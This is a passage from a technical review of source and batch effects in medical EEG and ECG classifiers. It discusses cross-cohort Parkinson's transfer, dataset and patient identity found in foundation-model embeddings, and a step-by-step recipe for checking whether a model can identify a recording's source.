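| Portland, Oregon | 38 | 21 | 32 | 2,000 | Open |
| South Dakota | 13 | 4 | High-density | 500 | Open |

San Diego used BioSemi amplifiers, and Portland used a mobile TMSi system. New Mexico and Iowa both used Brain Vision equipment, but with different reference electrodes. An EEG channel measures the voltage between an electrode and the reference, so the same brain activity produces different signals in these two cohorts.

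The team resampled every recording to 64 Hz, which leaves only frequencies below 32 Hz and so excludes mains hum. They cut each channel into windows of about 256 seconds, padded shorter recordings with zeros, and turned each window into a spectrogram, an image of how the strength of each frequency changes over time. Their diagnostic network takes one channel's spectrogram at a time as input. It classifies a person as a patient if the average predicted probability across that person's spectrograms is at least 0.5.

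### Testing the features for cohort identity

To test for source signatures, the team classified the embeddings of single spectrograms by cohort. They used five-fold cross-validation and kept all of a person's data on the same side of each split. In most folds the accuracy was above 90% and the AUROC above 0.97. Always guessing Iowa would give an accuracy of 44%, which is Iowa's share of the spectrograms.

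One electrode's signal was therefore usually enough to identify the cohort, even without mains hum. Recording length may have helped. The median Iowa recording lasts about 149 seconds and leaves over 40% of the window empty, while the Portland recordings fill it. Eye closure, which strengthens the alpha rhythm, may also have helped, since only the New Mexico cohort was recorded partly with eyes closed. The study tested neither explanation and did not repeat the test on controls alone. It also leaves unclear whether the network that produced the embeddings had learned to diagnose the disease or to identify the cohort.

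### Seventy-five combinations of training and test cohorts

Rasmussen and colleagues trained the diagnostic network on every possible set of one to four cohorts and tested it separately on each cohort left out. With n training cohorts, the number of combinations is

C(5, n) · (5 − n),

where C(5, n) is the number of ways to choose n cohorts from five. This gives 20, 30, 20 and 5 combinations for n from 1 to 4, or 75 in total. The last five are ordinary leave-source-out cross-validation.

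The team also compared using all channels with using only the best two, four or eight. They chose them by cross-validation within the training cohorts, so the test cohort did not influence the choice. The next table shows mean accuracy with all channels. Its second column, calculated from the counts above, shows the accuracy of always guessing the larger group in the test cohort.

| Test cohort | Larger group | 1 training cohort | 2 | 3 | 4 |
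|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | 51.8% | 56.7% | 65.8% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| Iowa | 66.4% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 71.1% | 77.0% |
| San Diego | 51.6% | 62.1% | 62.9% | 62.9% | 64.5% |
| Portland | 64.4% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 69.1% | 72.9% |
| South Dakota | 76.5% | 82.4% | 90.2% | 89.7% | 82.4% |
| *Average* | *62.1%* | *67.8%* | *71.8%* | *72.8%* | *70.8%* |

Accuracy rose on average with the second and third training cohorts, then fell slightly with the fourth, though each score in the last column comes from a single run. Each added cohort also added people, and the study did not control for this, so the gains may come from larger training sets as much as from greater variety.

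The highest accuracy in the study, 94.1%, is the best of 80 averages across test cohorts, training set sizes and channel settings. It is the mean of four runs on South Dakota with three training cohorts and eight channels, and corresponds to 16 of 17 people. Calling everyone a patient would get 13 right, or 76%, which is within the 95% confidence interval for 16 out of 17 (71% to almost 100%). With all four other cohorts in training, the eight-channel version got 14 people right, and the two- and four-channel versions got only 12.

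The lowest average was 54.5%, for New Mexico with one training cohort and two channels. Most results were between 60% and 75%, well below the headline figure but not unusual for this task. In *EEG-Bench* (Kastrati, Bürki and colleagues, 2025), five models reached a balanced accuracy of 60% to 67% on a Parkinson's dataset they had not trained on. They scored 53% to 69% on pooled Parkinson's data, so holding out a dataset made little difference.

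Diagnosis is also difficult within a single cohort. Zulfiqar trained five networks on New Mexico and San Diego separately, with different people in the training and test sets. Accuracy was 67% to 71% in New Mexico and 60% to 70% in San Diego. These figures are somewhat optimistic because Zulfiqar also used the test folds to select the final version of each network. Much of the weakness in the cross-cohort results may therefore come from the difficulty of the diagnosis rather than the change of cohort.

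*GEPD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports better transfer. Its network scored 98.1% within one dataset and 84.3% when trained on a small Iowa dataset and tested on the New Mexico dataset. Six other networks scored 71% to 80% on the same transfer. The study tested transfer only from Iowa to New Mexico.

Zulfiqar points out that scores near 100% on small Parkinson's datasets often come from splits that put segments of one person's EEG in both the training and test sets. If that happened here, part of the 14-point drop reflects recognition of individual people rather than cohorts.

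### Why transfer depends on the direction

Rasmussen and colleagues emphasise that transfer from cohort A to cohort B can differ from transfer from B to A. Accuracy on South Dakota averaged 87.7% when New Mexico was in the training set, but accuracy on New Mexico averaged only 60.6% when South Dakota was in the training set. These figures appear to average over every training set that includes the named cohort, so they do not isolate the effect of training on that cohort alone.

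The team explains the asymmetry with a standard bound from learning theory. For a model f trained on a set of cohorts S and tested on a cohort t,

R_t(f) ≤ R_S(f) + disc(S, t) + λ.

R_t and R_S are the model's error rates on the test and training cohorts. The discrepancy, disc(S, t), measures how much the cohorts' data differ, and λ is the error of the best single model for both cohorts. A low training error therefore doesn't guarantee a low test error if the test cohort is very different.

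The discrepancy between two cohorts is usually defined to be the same in both directions, however, so it cannot by itself explain an asymmetry in transfer. The cohorts must also differ in how much a model can learn from them or how hard they are to classify. For example, a large, varied cohort may contain most of the patterns in a small, uniform one, along with many more that the small one lacks.

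The share of patients in the test cohort can also affect accuracy. A model that called everyone a patient would score 76.5% in South Dakota and 48.2% in New Mexico, a gap of 28 points, close to the observed gap of 27. With all channels, accuracy in all ten pairs of cohorts was higher when the model was tested on the cohort with the larger share of patients. Much of the reported asymmetry could therefore reflect the share of patients in the test set. Balanced accuracy or AUROC for each direction would help to settle this.

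### A recognisable source does not make a model useless

An embedding can contain information about both the cohort and the disease. For example, one number in the embedding could separate Iowa from Portland, while another could separate patients from controls within each cohort. A cohort classifier would use the first number, and a diagnostic model could use the second.

Identifying the cohort also does little to help a model trained on these five cohorts separate patients from controls. By the published counts, the source-only AUROC is 0.59. Predicting the larger group in each cohort is 62.1% accurate, compared with 61.1% for labelling everyone a patient. To do much better, a model has to distinguish patients from controls within a cohort.

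The stronger evidence comes from the held-out cohorts. Everyone in the test set belongs to the same cohort, so recognising it cannot separate patients from controls. The published recall and precision give these counts for models trained on the other four cohorts with all channels:

| Held-out cohort | Patients classified correctly | Controls classified correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
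| New Mexico | 16 of 27 | 16 of 29 | 57% |
| Iowa | 77 of 81 | 17 of 41 | 68% |
| San Diego | 5 of 15 | 15 of 16 | 64% |
| Portland | 26 of 38 | 17 of 21 | 75% |
| South Dakota | 10 of 13 | 4 of 4 | 88% |

Balanced accuracy averages 70%, compared with 50% for a model given only the cohort. A Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test, which compares patients with controls within each cohort and then combines the results, puts overall performance about six standard deviations above chance. The models must have learned something that distinguishes patients from controls across institutions, although the New Mexico result alone could easily be luck.

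The models may have detected the effects of medication rather than the disease itself, because where a cohort recorded medication, the team used recordings made while patients were taking it. Zhang and colleagues used patients who had been off levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, for at least 12 hours. Their result makes drug effects less likely to be the whole explanation, though it comes from a different network.

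Differences between cohorts can harm a model's predictions even if the model does not use them as a shortcut. The models classified 101 of 122 people in Iowa as patients, but only 6 of 31 in San Diego. A shift in the signal may have raised the predicted probabilities in Iowa and lowered them in San Diego while the cutoff stayed at 0.5. Such a model might rank people reasonably well but need a new cutoff at each hospital.

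*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing* (2022) gives more direct evidence that information in a model need not bias its predictions. The study compared models whose embeddings revealed patients' ages about equally well, with average errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age after training on balanced data and by 47% after training on biased data. The amount of age information in the embeddings could not predict which models were unfair.

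Dementia research suggests that the strength of the disease's own signs also matters. Belloli, Bruno and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizability of EEG-Based DEMENTIA Classifiers*, studied EEGs from 739 people at centres in Latin America and Turkey, recorded with 21 to 128 electrodes at sampling rates of 200 to 2,048 Hz. Classifiers separated Alzheimer's patients from controls with an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.83 within centres, and performance stayed largely stable at centres left out of training.

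The same method transferred poorly for mild cognitive impairment, a less severe condition. It performed at chance on data from a Colombian centre and reached an AUROC of only 0.57 on data from a Turkish one. Even within the Colombian centre the AUROC was only 0.52, so the change of equipment cannot fully explain the poor result.

### Alternating patients and controls within a hospital

A cohort with both patients and controls can still have batch effects if the hospital records the two groups at different times. Suppose a noise measurement starts at 1 in the first month and rises by one unit a month as the electrodes wear. If the hospital records patients in months 1 to 3 and controls in months 4 to 6, the averages are 2 for patients and 5 for controls, even if the disease has no effect on the signal. A change of technician, room or software between the two periods would have a similar effect.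 If the hospital alternates patients and controls over the six months, both groups average about 3.5.

A random split cannot reveal this problem, and holding out one period does not help either, because that period contains only one diagnosis. Correcting the data afterwards would remove signs of the disease along with the batch effect. *Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* warns of this in gene-expression data and recommends assigning samples to batches at random.

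Recording blocks might strongly affect EEG classification, but the size of the effect is disputed for experiments in which volunteers looked at pictures. *Training on the test set?* (2018) obtained near-perfect accuracy with labels that varied only by block and were unrelated to the pictures. When the analysis kept whole blocks out of training, accuracy on the original data fell to chance. A reply, *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification* (2020), argues that slow drift contributed little to the original result and that the critics' long sessions without breaks had exaggerated the drift's effect.

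Wong, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRCC*, addressed the problem when they collected EEGs from 416 people with major depression and 411 controls at seven sites. At site 5, they alternated patients and controls under identical conditions. Collaborators at site 1 had recorded the patients in one concentrated period and the controls afterwards. The team kept those data to study the effects of block recording.

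Sites 1 and 5 served as test sites because each of the other five had almost all patients or almost all controls. This imbalance creates a strong shortcut in training, because guessing the more common group at each remaining site would give a balanced accuracy of at least 94% with either test site held out.

To discourage the shortcut, Wong and colleagues used domain-adversarial training with separate source heads for patients and controls, so that the diagnosis could not help either head identify the site. They also trained the network to give similar embeddings to people with the same diagnosis at different sites, and different embeddings to people with different diagnoses at the same site. These are the balanced accuracies:

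| Test site | Eyes | New people from the training sites | People from the unseen site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site 1 (separate blocks) | Open | 83.2% | 64.5% |
| | Closed | 84.8% | 65.9% |
| Site 5 (alternating) | Open | 81.6% | 56.3% |
| | Closed | 80.2% | 67.1% |
| *Average* | | *82.4%* | *63.4%* |

The best competing method averaged 52.7% at unseen sites, barely above chance. On eyes-open recordings from site 1, removing CRCC's adversarial part lowered its score from 64.5% to 52.9%. Wong and colleagues also report scores of 76% to 82% at unseen sites, but they got these by choosing the stage of training that did best on the test site.

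The comparison between sites 1 and 5 does not show how much alternation helped. Site 5 had only 60 people, and its patients had milder depression, with an average score of 14 on the Hamilton scale compared with 24 at site 1. A direct test would require one hospital to record similar groups of people both in alternation and in separate blocks.

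## EEG foundation models: dataset membership in learned features

A classifier could identify the Parkinson's cohorts from the embeddings of a network built for that one study. Many EEG projects now take their embeddings from a foundation model that other researchers have trained on thousands of hours of recordings. Varied training data did not make the functional MRI models that Tao and colleagues tested insensitive to where a recording came from, and EEG models are no different. In *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks*, Zare (2026) could tell two datasets apart perfectly from the embeddings of five different models.

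### How the models and the probe work

Developers usually pretrain an EEG foundation model without using diagnoses. They cut recordings into short pieces, hide some of them, and train the network to fill them in from the rest. To do this, the network has to learn regularities, such as how a rhythm continues or how neighbouring electrodes resemble each other. A filter or a reference electrode affects both the hidden and visible pieces, so information about the equipment probably also helps the network fill in the hidden ones. Nothing in the task rewards the network for discarding that information.

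The part of the network that turns a recording into an embedding is the encoder. These are the five that Zare tested:

| Encoder | Parameters | Pretraining data | Pretraining task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaBraM | 5.8 million | 2,500 hours | Predict codes that stand for the hidden pieces |
| EEGMamba | 3.3 million | 16,724 hours | Reconstruct the hidden pieces |
| CBraMod | 4.9 million | Over 9,000 hours | Reconstruct the hidden pieces |
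| REVE | 69.4 million | Over 60,000 hours | Reconstruct the hidden pieces |
| BIOT | 3.2 million | Six EEG datasets | Contrast examples with one another, plus other tasks |

Zare kept each encoder frozen and trained a probe on its embeddings:

1. Cut each recording into four-second windows and pass them through the encoder.
2. Average the windows' embeddings, which gives one list of numbers per recording.
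3. Standardise each number, using only the training recordings to set the scale. In one version, also reduce the list to 50 principal components.
4. Train a logistic regression to predict which dataset the recording belongs to.
5. Measure the AUROC on the test recordings, and repeat for five folds.

A logistic regression multiplies each number in the embedding x by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

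p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·x + b))).

Training the probe changes only the weights w and the constant b, so if it does well on new recordings, the information was already in the embedding, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. This does not show that a diagnostic model would use that information. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) recovered most hand-designed EEG measurements from the inner layers of three foundation models, but needed a further experiment to find out whether the models used them.

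### A perfect score and four controls

One of the two datasets, ds004504, contains 88 Greek participants: 36 with Alzheimer's disease, 23 with frontotemporal dementia and 29 who are healthy. The other, CAUEEG, comes from Chung-Ang University Hospital in Seoul. Zare used 1,187 of its recordings: 459 from people with normal cognition, 417 from those with mild cognitive impairment and 311 from those with dementia.

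The probe reached an AUROC of 1.000 with every encoder, so it ranked every recording from one dataset above every recording from the other. It also scored 1.000 with 50 components, so it did not need the full embedding to separate the datasets. This matters most for REVE, whose embedding had 38,912 numbers, about 30 per recording in the pool. With that many numbers, a weighted sum can separate almost any two groups in the training data, even arbitrary ones.

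Zare then ran four controls:

| Control | Encoders | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset labels shuffled 20 times | All five | 0.488 to 0.506 on average |
| Equal samples of 88 and 88, drawn ten times | All five | 1.000 |
| A second pair of Western datasets | REVE | 1.000 |
| Same frequency range and scale for both datasets | REVE | 0.9991, or 0.9998 with 50 components |

In the first control, the probe scored at chance with shuffled labels. It could have scored well if it were flexible enough to produce a high score with arbitrary labels, or if test data had leaked into training. The original result therefore depends on a real link between the embeddings and the datasets.

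The second control addresses the unequal sizes, which affect AUROC less than accuracy. It also shows that 176 recordings are enough for a perfect result. A companion paper, *Cross-Cohort Spectral-Temporal Dissociation in Frozen EEG Foundation-Model Representations* (Zare, 2026), uses the encoder BENDR instead of EEGMamba and reports balanced accuracies of 0.977 to 1.000 on samples of this size, or at most about four errors in 176 recordings. The two papers share CAUEEG and some stored embeddings, so the companion paper is not an independent replication.

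For the third control, Zare paired the Greek dataset with data from 50 people in ds003490, an American study of Parkinson's patients and controls. REVE's embeddings again separated the datasets perfectly, so the effect is not limited to comparisons between Korean and Western data. The two datasets still differ in mains frequency, illness and processing.

The fourth control is the most informative because Zare had prepared the two original datasets differently. Zare applied a 0.5–70 Hz filter and a 50 Hz notch filter to the Greek recordings and rescaled each one to a standard deviation of 1. The Korean recordings had a 60 Hz notch filter and were left in volts, without rescaling. Scalp EEG usually measures tens of microvolts, so if the dataset probe used these same inputs, as it appears to have done, the Korean values were tens of thousands of times smaller than the Greek ones. The features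 of an encoder that does not rescale its own inputs would almost certainly reflect that difference.

Zare therefore limited both datasets to 0.5–40 Hz, which removes most of the mains hum, and rescaled every four-second window. REVE's AUROC fell only to 0.9991, so the probe misranked about one pair in 1,100. Neither mains hum nor scale can explain a score that high. Zare did not run this control on the other four encoders, so their perfect scores could depend more on the difference in scale.

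### What a perfect score leaves open

As Zare points out, the test cannot rank the encoders, because all five have the highest possible score. The AUROC would be the same even if REVE's embeddings separated the datasets by a wide margin and BIOT's by a narrow one. A harder comparison, between hospitals with the same equipment and similar patients, would be more likely to reveal differences between the encoders.

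The probe also cannot separate the possible causes, because device, electrode layout, processing, population and illness all differ between the two datasets. The mix of diagnoses is itself a clue to the source, since 35% of the Korean recordings come from people with mild cognitive impairment and none of the Greek ones do. Repeating the probe on only the 29 healthy Greek participants and the 459 Korean recordings with normal cognition would have removed most of the difference in illness, but not the differences in age or equipment.

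Zare also did not run the dataset probe on an untrained network or on simple hand-computed features. If those scored 1.000 too, the dataset signature would be easy to detect in the signal, and pretraining would only have failed to remove it. The result is therefore weak evidence about what the encoders learned.

In the companion paper, Zare used ComBat to try to remove the signature from REVE's embeddings. The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.994 to 0.437. This drop does not show that the signature was technical, because Zare had not set ComBat to preserve any differences between patients.

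The score below 0.5 is probably a side effect of the correction, which gives both datasets the same average over all recordings. If a dataset's average is slightly above that shared value in the training part, it must be slightly below it in the test part, so the probe tends to assign test recordings to the wrong dataset.

In the companion paper, Zare also tried to predict whether recordings within one collection, BrainLat, came from Argentina or Chile, using how long fluctuations in the strength of the alpha rhythm persist. Balanced accuracy was 0.544 with one average value per person and 0.456 with a value for each of 19 electrodes, neither distinguishable from chance. The 19 values did separate BrainLat from CAUEEG, with a balanced accuracy of 0.715. Sites within a collection may thus be harder to tell apart than whole collections, but the test had only 79 people and did not use the encoders'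 embeddings.

### Poor diagnosis from the same encoders

The encoders that separated the datasets well were much worse at diagnosis. Zare used them to distinguish normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia within CAUEEG, and compared them with 173 simple measurements, such as the relative power in five frequency bands at each electrode. Each score comes from the best of three types of classifier.

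| Input | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Simple measurements | 0.734 |
| BIOT | 0.677 |
| CBraMod | 0.669 |
| REVE | 0.568 |
| EEGMamba | 0.537 |
| LaBraM | 0.527 |

Some patients contributed more than one recording, and the public data do not identify these patients. Zare therefore repeated the comparison between REVE and the simple measurements on the 172 test recordings marked in CAUEEG as free of overlap with the training data. The simple measurements scored 0.717 and REVE scored 0.565, so repeated patients do not explain the gap.

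Zare also asked how much of an encoder's performance comes from pretraining. A network with random weights still turns each recording into many mixtures of the signal, and some of them may be useful to a probe. Comparing the random network with its pretrained version isolates the effect of the learned weights.

| Task | Encoder | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seizure or no seizure, 23 children with epilepsy | REVE | 0.793 | 0.691 |
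| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (ds004504) | REVE | 0.767 | 0.574 |
| Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia (ds004504) | BIOT | 0.687 | 0.633 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy (ds004504) | BIOT | 0.836 | 0.835 |
| Normal, mild impairment or dementia (CAUEEG) | REVE | 0.570 | 0.667 |

On CAUEEG, the random network beat the pretrained one by 0.09 to 0.10 in each of three runs. The difference is large, although the runs reused the same recordings and so are not independent confirmations. On the seizure task, pretraining clearly helped.

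Shuffled labels served as a control for diagnosis as well. The p-value is

p = (1 + shuffles that score at least as high as the real labels) / (1 + all shuffles).

Zare averaged each person's REVE embeddings and got an AUROC of 0.670 for distinguishing Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia. Nine of the 100 shuffles did at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.099. With only 59 people, a fairly high AUROC can easily arise by chance. BIOT's AUROC on the same task was 0.687, and one of the 100 shuffles did at least as well, giving a p-value of 0.020. Zare did not run this shuffling control for diagnosis on CAUEEG.

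A further experiment fine-tuned REVE on Western recordings, once with the correct diagnoses and once with scrambled ones, then tested it on a two-class version of CAUEEG. It scored 0.8397 with the correct diagnoses and 0.8392 with the scrambled ones. This gives no sign that the correct diagnoses helped, but it does not prove that they made no difference, because the correct-label runs could train for up to 20 passes through the data and the scrambled-label runs for only 10.

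### Why dataset membership does not explain the poor diagnosis

The large amount of dataset information in the encoders' embeddings does not seem to explain why they diagnosed badly. Zare trained and tested each diagnostic probe within CAUEEG, where every recording had the same dataset label, so recognising the dataset could neither help nor mislead the probe. All five encoders also had the same membership score, while their diagnostic scores ranged from 0.527 to 0.677.

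Pooling the two datasets would create a weak shortcut. If the task were to separate dementia from normal or healthy cognition, ds004504 would supply 16% of the positives and 6% of the negatives. Predicting from dataset membership alone would then give an AUROC of only 0.55, by the formula for two sources.

A better explanation may be that the CAUEEG recordings were left in volts. A network pretrained on larger inputs might produce nearly uninformative embeddings from values so close to zero. The units would not affect the simple measurements, because most of them are ratios and the classifier standardises the rest. The random-weight results fit this explanation. Pretraining helped or made no difference on the two datasets that Zare had rescaled, and it hurt on CAUEEG. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and Zare did not test the effect of the units on the frozen encoders.

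Zare also altered two of the encoders, stretching LaBraM's table of electrode positions to fit a different number of channels and rewriting part of EEGMamba to run on a laptop. Zare did not check that the rewritten EEGMamba's output matched the original's. The two altered encoders had the lowest scores on CAUEEG. The results are therefore a good reason to compare foundation models with a simple baseline before using them, but weak evidence about how well the encoders would diagnose dementia when used as their developers intended.

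### BrainPro: a weaker signature that remains readable

Some developers try to make their embeddings depend less on the recording set-up. *BrainPro* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) matches the electrodes of every dataset to a common map of 60 positions, so that electrodes in the same place on the scalp share weights. It has one encoder for all recordings and three additional branches, for emotion experiments, movement experiments and everything else.

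The team used probes to predict the dataset from frozen embeddings, separately within each of the three groups. Otherwise, a probe could distinguish two datasets by what people were doing, such as watching emotional films in one and imagining hand movements in the other. Each test set was a continuous block of about 20% of a dataset's windows, which limits how many neighbouring windows are split between training and test sets.

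In all three groups, the dataset was harder to identify from BrainPro's matching branch than from CBraMod, but the probes could still identify it. The dataset was easier to identify from the emotion branch and the branch for other recordings than from BrainPro's shared encoder, so specialising in a type of experiment may have brought back some of the dataset's signature.

Ding and colleagues also trained probes to predict the type of experiment and tested them on a dataset left out of training. Balanced accuracy was 0.675 with BrainPro's shared encoder and 0.652 with CBraMod, compared with 0.333 by chance. As with the Parkinson's cohorts, the embeddings contained useful information that transferred to new sources, even though the sources could still be identified.

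The comparison with CBraMod may favor BrainPro. The team lists a width of 32 for BrainPro's main layers, while CBraMod's embedding has 200 numbers, so a probe may have had less information to use from BrainPro. The two models also had different pretraining data, and BrainPro had been trained on the datasets used in the test. The authors caution that showing independence from device, laboratory and processing would require experiments that control those factors.

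A weaker dataset signature does not guarantee better predictions. Steglich, Meyer zu Bexten and colleagues (2026), in *Representational and Functional Robustness to Electrode Montages in EEG Foundation Models*, removed electrodes from recordings and measured the effect on four encoders. Large changes in the embeddings did not always reduce a probe's accuracy much, and accuracy sometimes fell even when the embeddings stayed stable.

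### The patient as the smallest source

A single patient can also act as a source, as people with repeated scans did in ADHD-200. Each person's EEG has stable features, and a permanent diagnosis means that all or none of a person's windows are positive. The source-only AUROC is therefore 1 if every person has windows in both the training and test sets.

Ugail, Wirt and Howard (2026), in *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features*, measured how strong these personal features are. They took recordings of 15 people on four days spread over 199 days, and computed 630 features from the power in different frequency bands. They then divided the variance of each feature into a part due to the person (σ²_person), a part due to the day (σ²_day) and a remainder (σ²_rest). The person's share is

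σ²_person / (σ²_person + σ²_day + σ²_rest).

The person's share averaged 70.2%, compared with 2.4% for the day. In a second dataset, with 103 people and 14 recording runs each, the person accounted for 80.7% and the run for 2.9%. A classifier trained on the first day's recordings recognised the 15 people on the last day with a balanced accuracy of 75%, compared with 7% by chance. The team kept every window, including noisy ones, so some of the person's share may come from recording conditions instead of the brain.

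To show the effect on diagnosis, Ugail and colleagues used EEGs from 33 people with major depression and 30 controls. They trained a logistic regression on two-second windows, with two ways of splitting the data:

| Method | AUROC per window | AUROC per person |
|---|---|---|
| Windows split at random | 0.9996 | 1.000 |
| Whole people held out | 0.939 | 0.959 |
| Identity only: recognise the person, then look up the diagnosis | – | 1.000 |

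The identity-only classifier, a source-only baseline with 63 sources, learned nothing about depression and still matched the perfect score. The random split also looked more reliable than it was, because the standard deviation of its per-window AUROC across repeats was only 0.0004, compared with 0.045 when whole people were held out. The score of 0.939 shows that the features distinguish the two groups, but one dataset is not enough to establish whether depression itself is the reason.

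### Personal identity in foundation-model embeddings

In *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, Lin, Wu and Jung (2026) looked for the same personal features in LaBraM, CBraMod and REVE. For four small datasets, they calculated the share of variation in the embeddings that lies between people. For comparison, the third column gives the share expected from random numbers, which is about (S − 1)/(N − 1) for S people and N windows.

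| Dataset | People | Share by chance | Share found | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental arithmetic or rest | 36 | 2.0% | 27–30% | 13–15 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy | 65 | 0.7% | 46–59% | 70–89 |
| Sleep-deprived or rested | 36 | 0.8% | 31–39% | 37–47 |
| High or low stress | 14 | 0.3% | 18–21% | 63–71 |

The personal shares are large, and they are more informative than the ratios the paper emphasises, which depend heavily on the number of windows. The stress data have a smaller personal share than the arithmetic data but a ratio almost five times as high. Fine-tuning the encoders on the task increased the personal share in every case, by 10 to 63 percentage points.

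Part of the personal signature comes from the background of the EEG spectrum, in which power declines steadily as frequency rises, more steeply in some people than in others. Removing this background from the recordings lowered the accuracy of a probe for personal identity by 9 to 19 points with LaBraM and CBraMod. It made little difference with REVE, where the probe still identified people almost perfectly.

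Lin and colleagues then removed the directions in the embeddings that separate one person's average from another's. After that, a linear probe could no longer identify individuals. On the mental arithmetic dataset, accuracy in distinguishing arithmetic from rest rose by 12 points with LaBraM, 6 with CBraMod and 7 with REVE. Each person in that dataset had recordings of both conditions, so identity could not help predict the task and instead acted as noise, much as a batch effect does when prevalence is equal in every source.

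The same correction cannot be evaluated for Alzheimer's disease. Each person is either a patient or a control, so removing all differences between people also removes the average difference between patients and controls. Recording more sessions would not help, because the diagnosis does not change between sessions. The correction was also incomplete for some embeddings. On the sleep data, a nonlinear probe still identified 56% of people from REVE's corrected embeddings.

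Scores on the stress dataset depended heavily on whether the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. When they did, an earlier study reported a balanced accuracy of 0.90. When Lin and colleagues tested on people who were not in the training set, three foundation models and five other methods scored between 0.43 and 0.55, roughly chance. The embeddings still contained strong information about each person's identity, but recognising people from the training set does not help a model predict stress in someone new.

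Lin and colleagues argue that testing a model only on people absent from its training data is necessary but not sufficient, because the model can still rely on a personal trait that correlates with the diagnosis. Their measurements show that such traits can be recovered from the embeddings, but not that the diagnostic probes used them. Age is a plausible example. In the CAUEEG recordings that Zare analysed in the companion paper, people with normal cognition were 65.1 years old on average and people with dementia were 76.6. If the ages are roughly normally distributed, age alone would separate the two groups with an AUROC of about 0.82. A model that only estimated age from the EEG could approach that score on people it had never seen, but would fall to chance at a clinic where patients and controls did not differ in age.

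## Running and reporting a source check

A perfect source score, like the one Zare obtained for the EEG foundation models, leaves its cause open. A team can narrow down the cause, and find out how much it matters for diagnosis, by adding some steps to the basic recipe for a source classifier:

1. Choose the batch unit: hospital, device, operator or recording date.
2. Remove duplicate recordings, both within and across datasets.
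3. Split the data by patient and, where possible, by date.
4. Train the source classifier and compare it with baselines that do not use the signal.
5. Repeat the test within one diagnosis.
6. Look for the cue that identifies the source.
7. Calculate the source-only baseline for the diagnosis.
8. Measure the diagnostic model within each source and on sources left out of training.

### Choosing the batch unit

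The batch unit is the type of group that the classifier has to predict. Most teams choose the hospital or the dataset, because public files usually identify those. But one hospital can contain several batches, as Peking University does in ADHD-200. If a hospital records its sickest patients on one machine and everyone else on another, a check by hospital will miss that a model could use machine differences as a shortcut to predict illness.

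Batch units are often nested. An operator works on particular devices, and each recording date belongs to one or a few operators. A classifier may therefore tell two operators apart by recognising their devices. Comparing operators who used the same device, or dates on which the same operator worked, avoids this by holding the larger unit constant. If each operator used only their own device, no analysis of the data can separate operator effects from device effects.

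### Removing duplicates across datasets

Public datasets often overlap because curators release the same recordings more than once. The combined Chapman–Ningbo release has 45,152 ECGs, of which 34,905 come from the Ningbo cohort. Most of the remaining 10,000 or so are also in a separate Chapman release, so a team that downloads both will have many recordings twice. PTB-XL is part of the training data for both the 2021 and the 2025 PhysioNet challenges. If a team pretrains a network on the 2021 data, PTB-XL is no longer a new source for testing it.

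Overlap between datasets makes a diagnostic model look better on a held-out source, because the model may have memorized some of the recordings, but it makes a source classifier look worse. Suppose two datasets of equal size share 10% of their recordings as identical copies. No classifier can distinguish the two copies of a shared recording, so the highest possible accuracy is 95%. A classifier that memorized one copy in training will mislabel the other when it appears in the test set.

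Leinonen and colleagues looked for duplicates in the Shandong data by comparing patient identifiers, age, sex, diagnoses, recording dates and numbers of samples. They found 144 ECGs that matched another on all of these, and 132 of them also had identical signals. The other 12 may be repeat recordings from the same day. Matching this information is therefore a quick way to find possible duplicates, but confirming them requires comparing the signals.

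Copies in different datasets are harder to find because exact matching fails if the curators changed the sampling rate, scale or patient identifiers. A team can instead convert all recordings to one sampling rate and scale, then look for pairs that correlate almost perfectly. If two databases have the same origin, the team can merge them into one source, as Leinonen and colleagues did, so that neither is treated as a "new" source for the other.

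### Splitting by patient and by date

Splitting the data by patient keeps a source classifier from identifying the hospital by recognising individual patients, but the classifier may still recognise recording dates. Recordings from one day may share a worn cable, a batch of electrodes or a technician's habits. If recordings from that day appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can use these shared features to infer the hospital. Holding out whole dates shows whether the classifier can still identify the hospital on days it wasn't trained on.

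A source check on a split that ignores dates is still worth running if the team tests its diagnostic model on the same kind of split, because the diagnostic model could then use the same short-lived traces of the source. Suppose a source classifier is 90% accurate when training and test recordings share dates, but close to chance on unseen dates. The traces it uses could inflate the diagnostic model's score under the first split, but would help little with patients who arrive next month.

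When the date is the batch unit, a team has to hold out something smaller than a whole date, such as some of the patients recorded on each date, because a classifier can't predict a date that was absent from its training data.

### Baselines and a repeat within one diagnosis

Several things other than the signal can identify a source, and each needs its own baseline. A team can compare the source classifier with a rule that always predicts the largest source, a classifier trained only on age and sex, and a classifier trained only on technical properties such as recording length and sampling rate. The last of these shows whether the source can be identified without analysing heartbeats or brain rhythms. A run with shuffled source labels should score at chance.

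The diagnosis-only baseline shows how much of a source classifier's accuracy the diagnosis could explain. The two invented hospitals in the source-only calculation each have 1,000 recordings, of which 400 at A and 20 at B are positive. A classifier that assigns every positive recording to A and every negative one to B is right for 400 + 980 of the 2,000 recordings, or 69%. If the disease is obvious from the signal, a source classifier could reach 69% without any batch effect.

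To rule out the disease as the explanation for the classifier's accuracy, the team can repeat the test among people with the same diagnosis. At these two hospitals, it could draw 600 negative recordings from each, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. If accuracy stays well above 50%, the disease cannot explain it. Age and other illnesses still could, so the team should also match the two groups on whatever else it knows about them. Repeating the test among positives would also be useful, but hospital B has too few positive recordings.

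### Finding the cue

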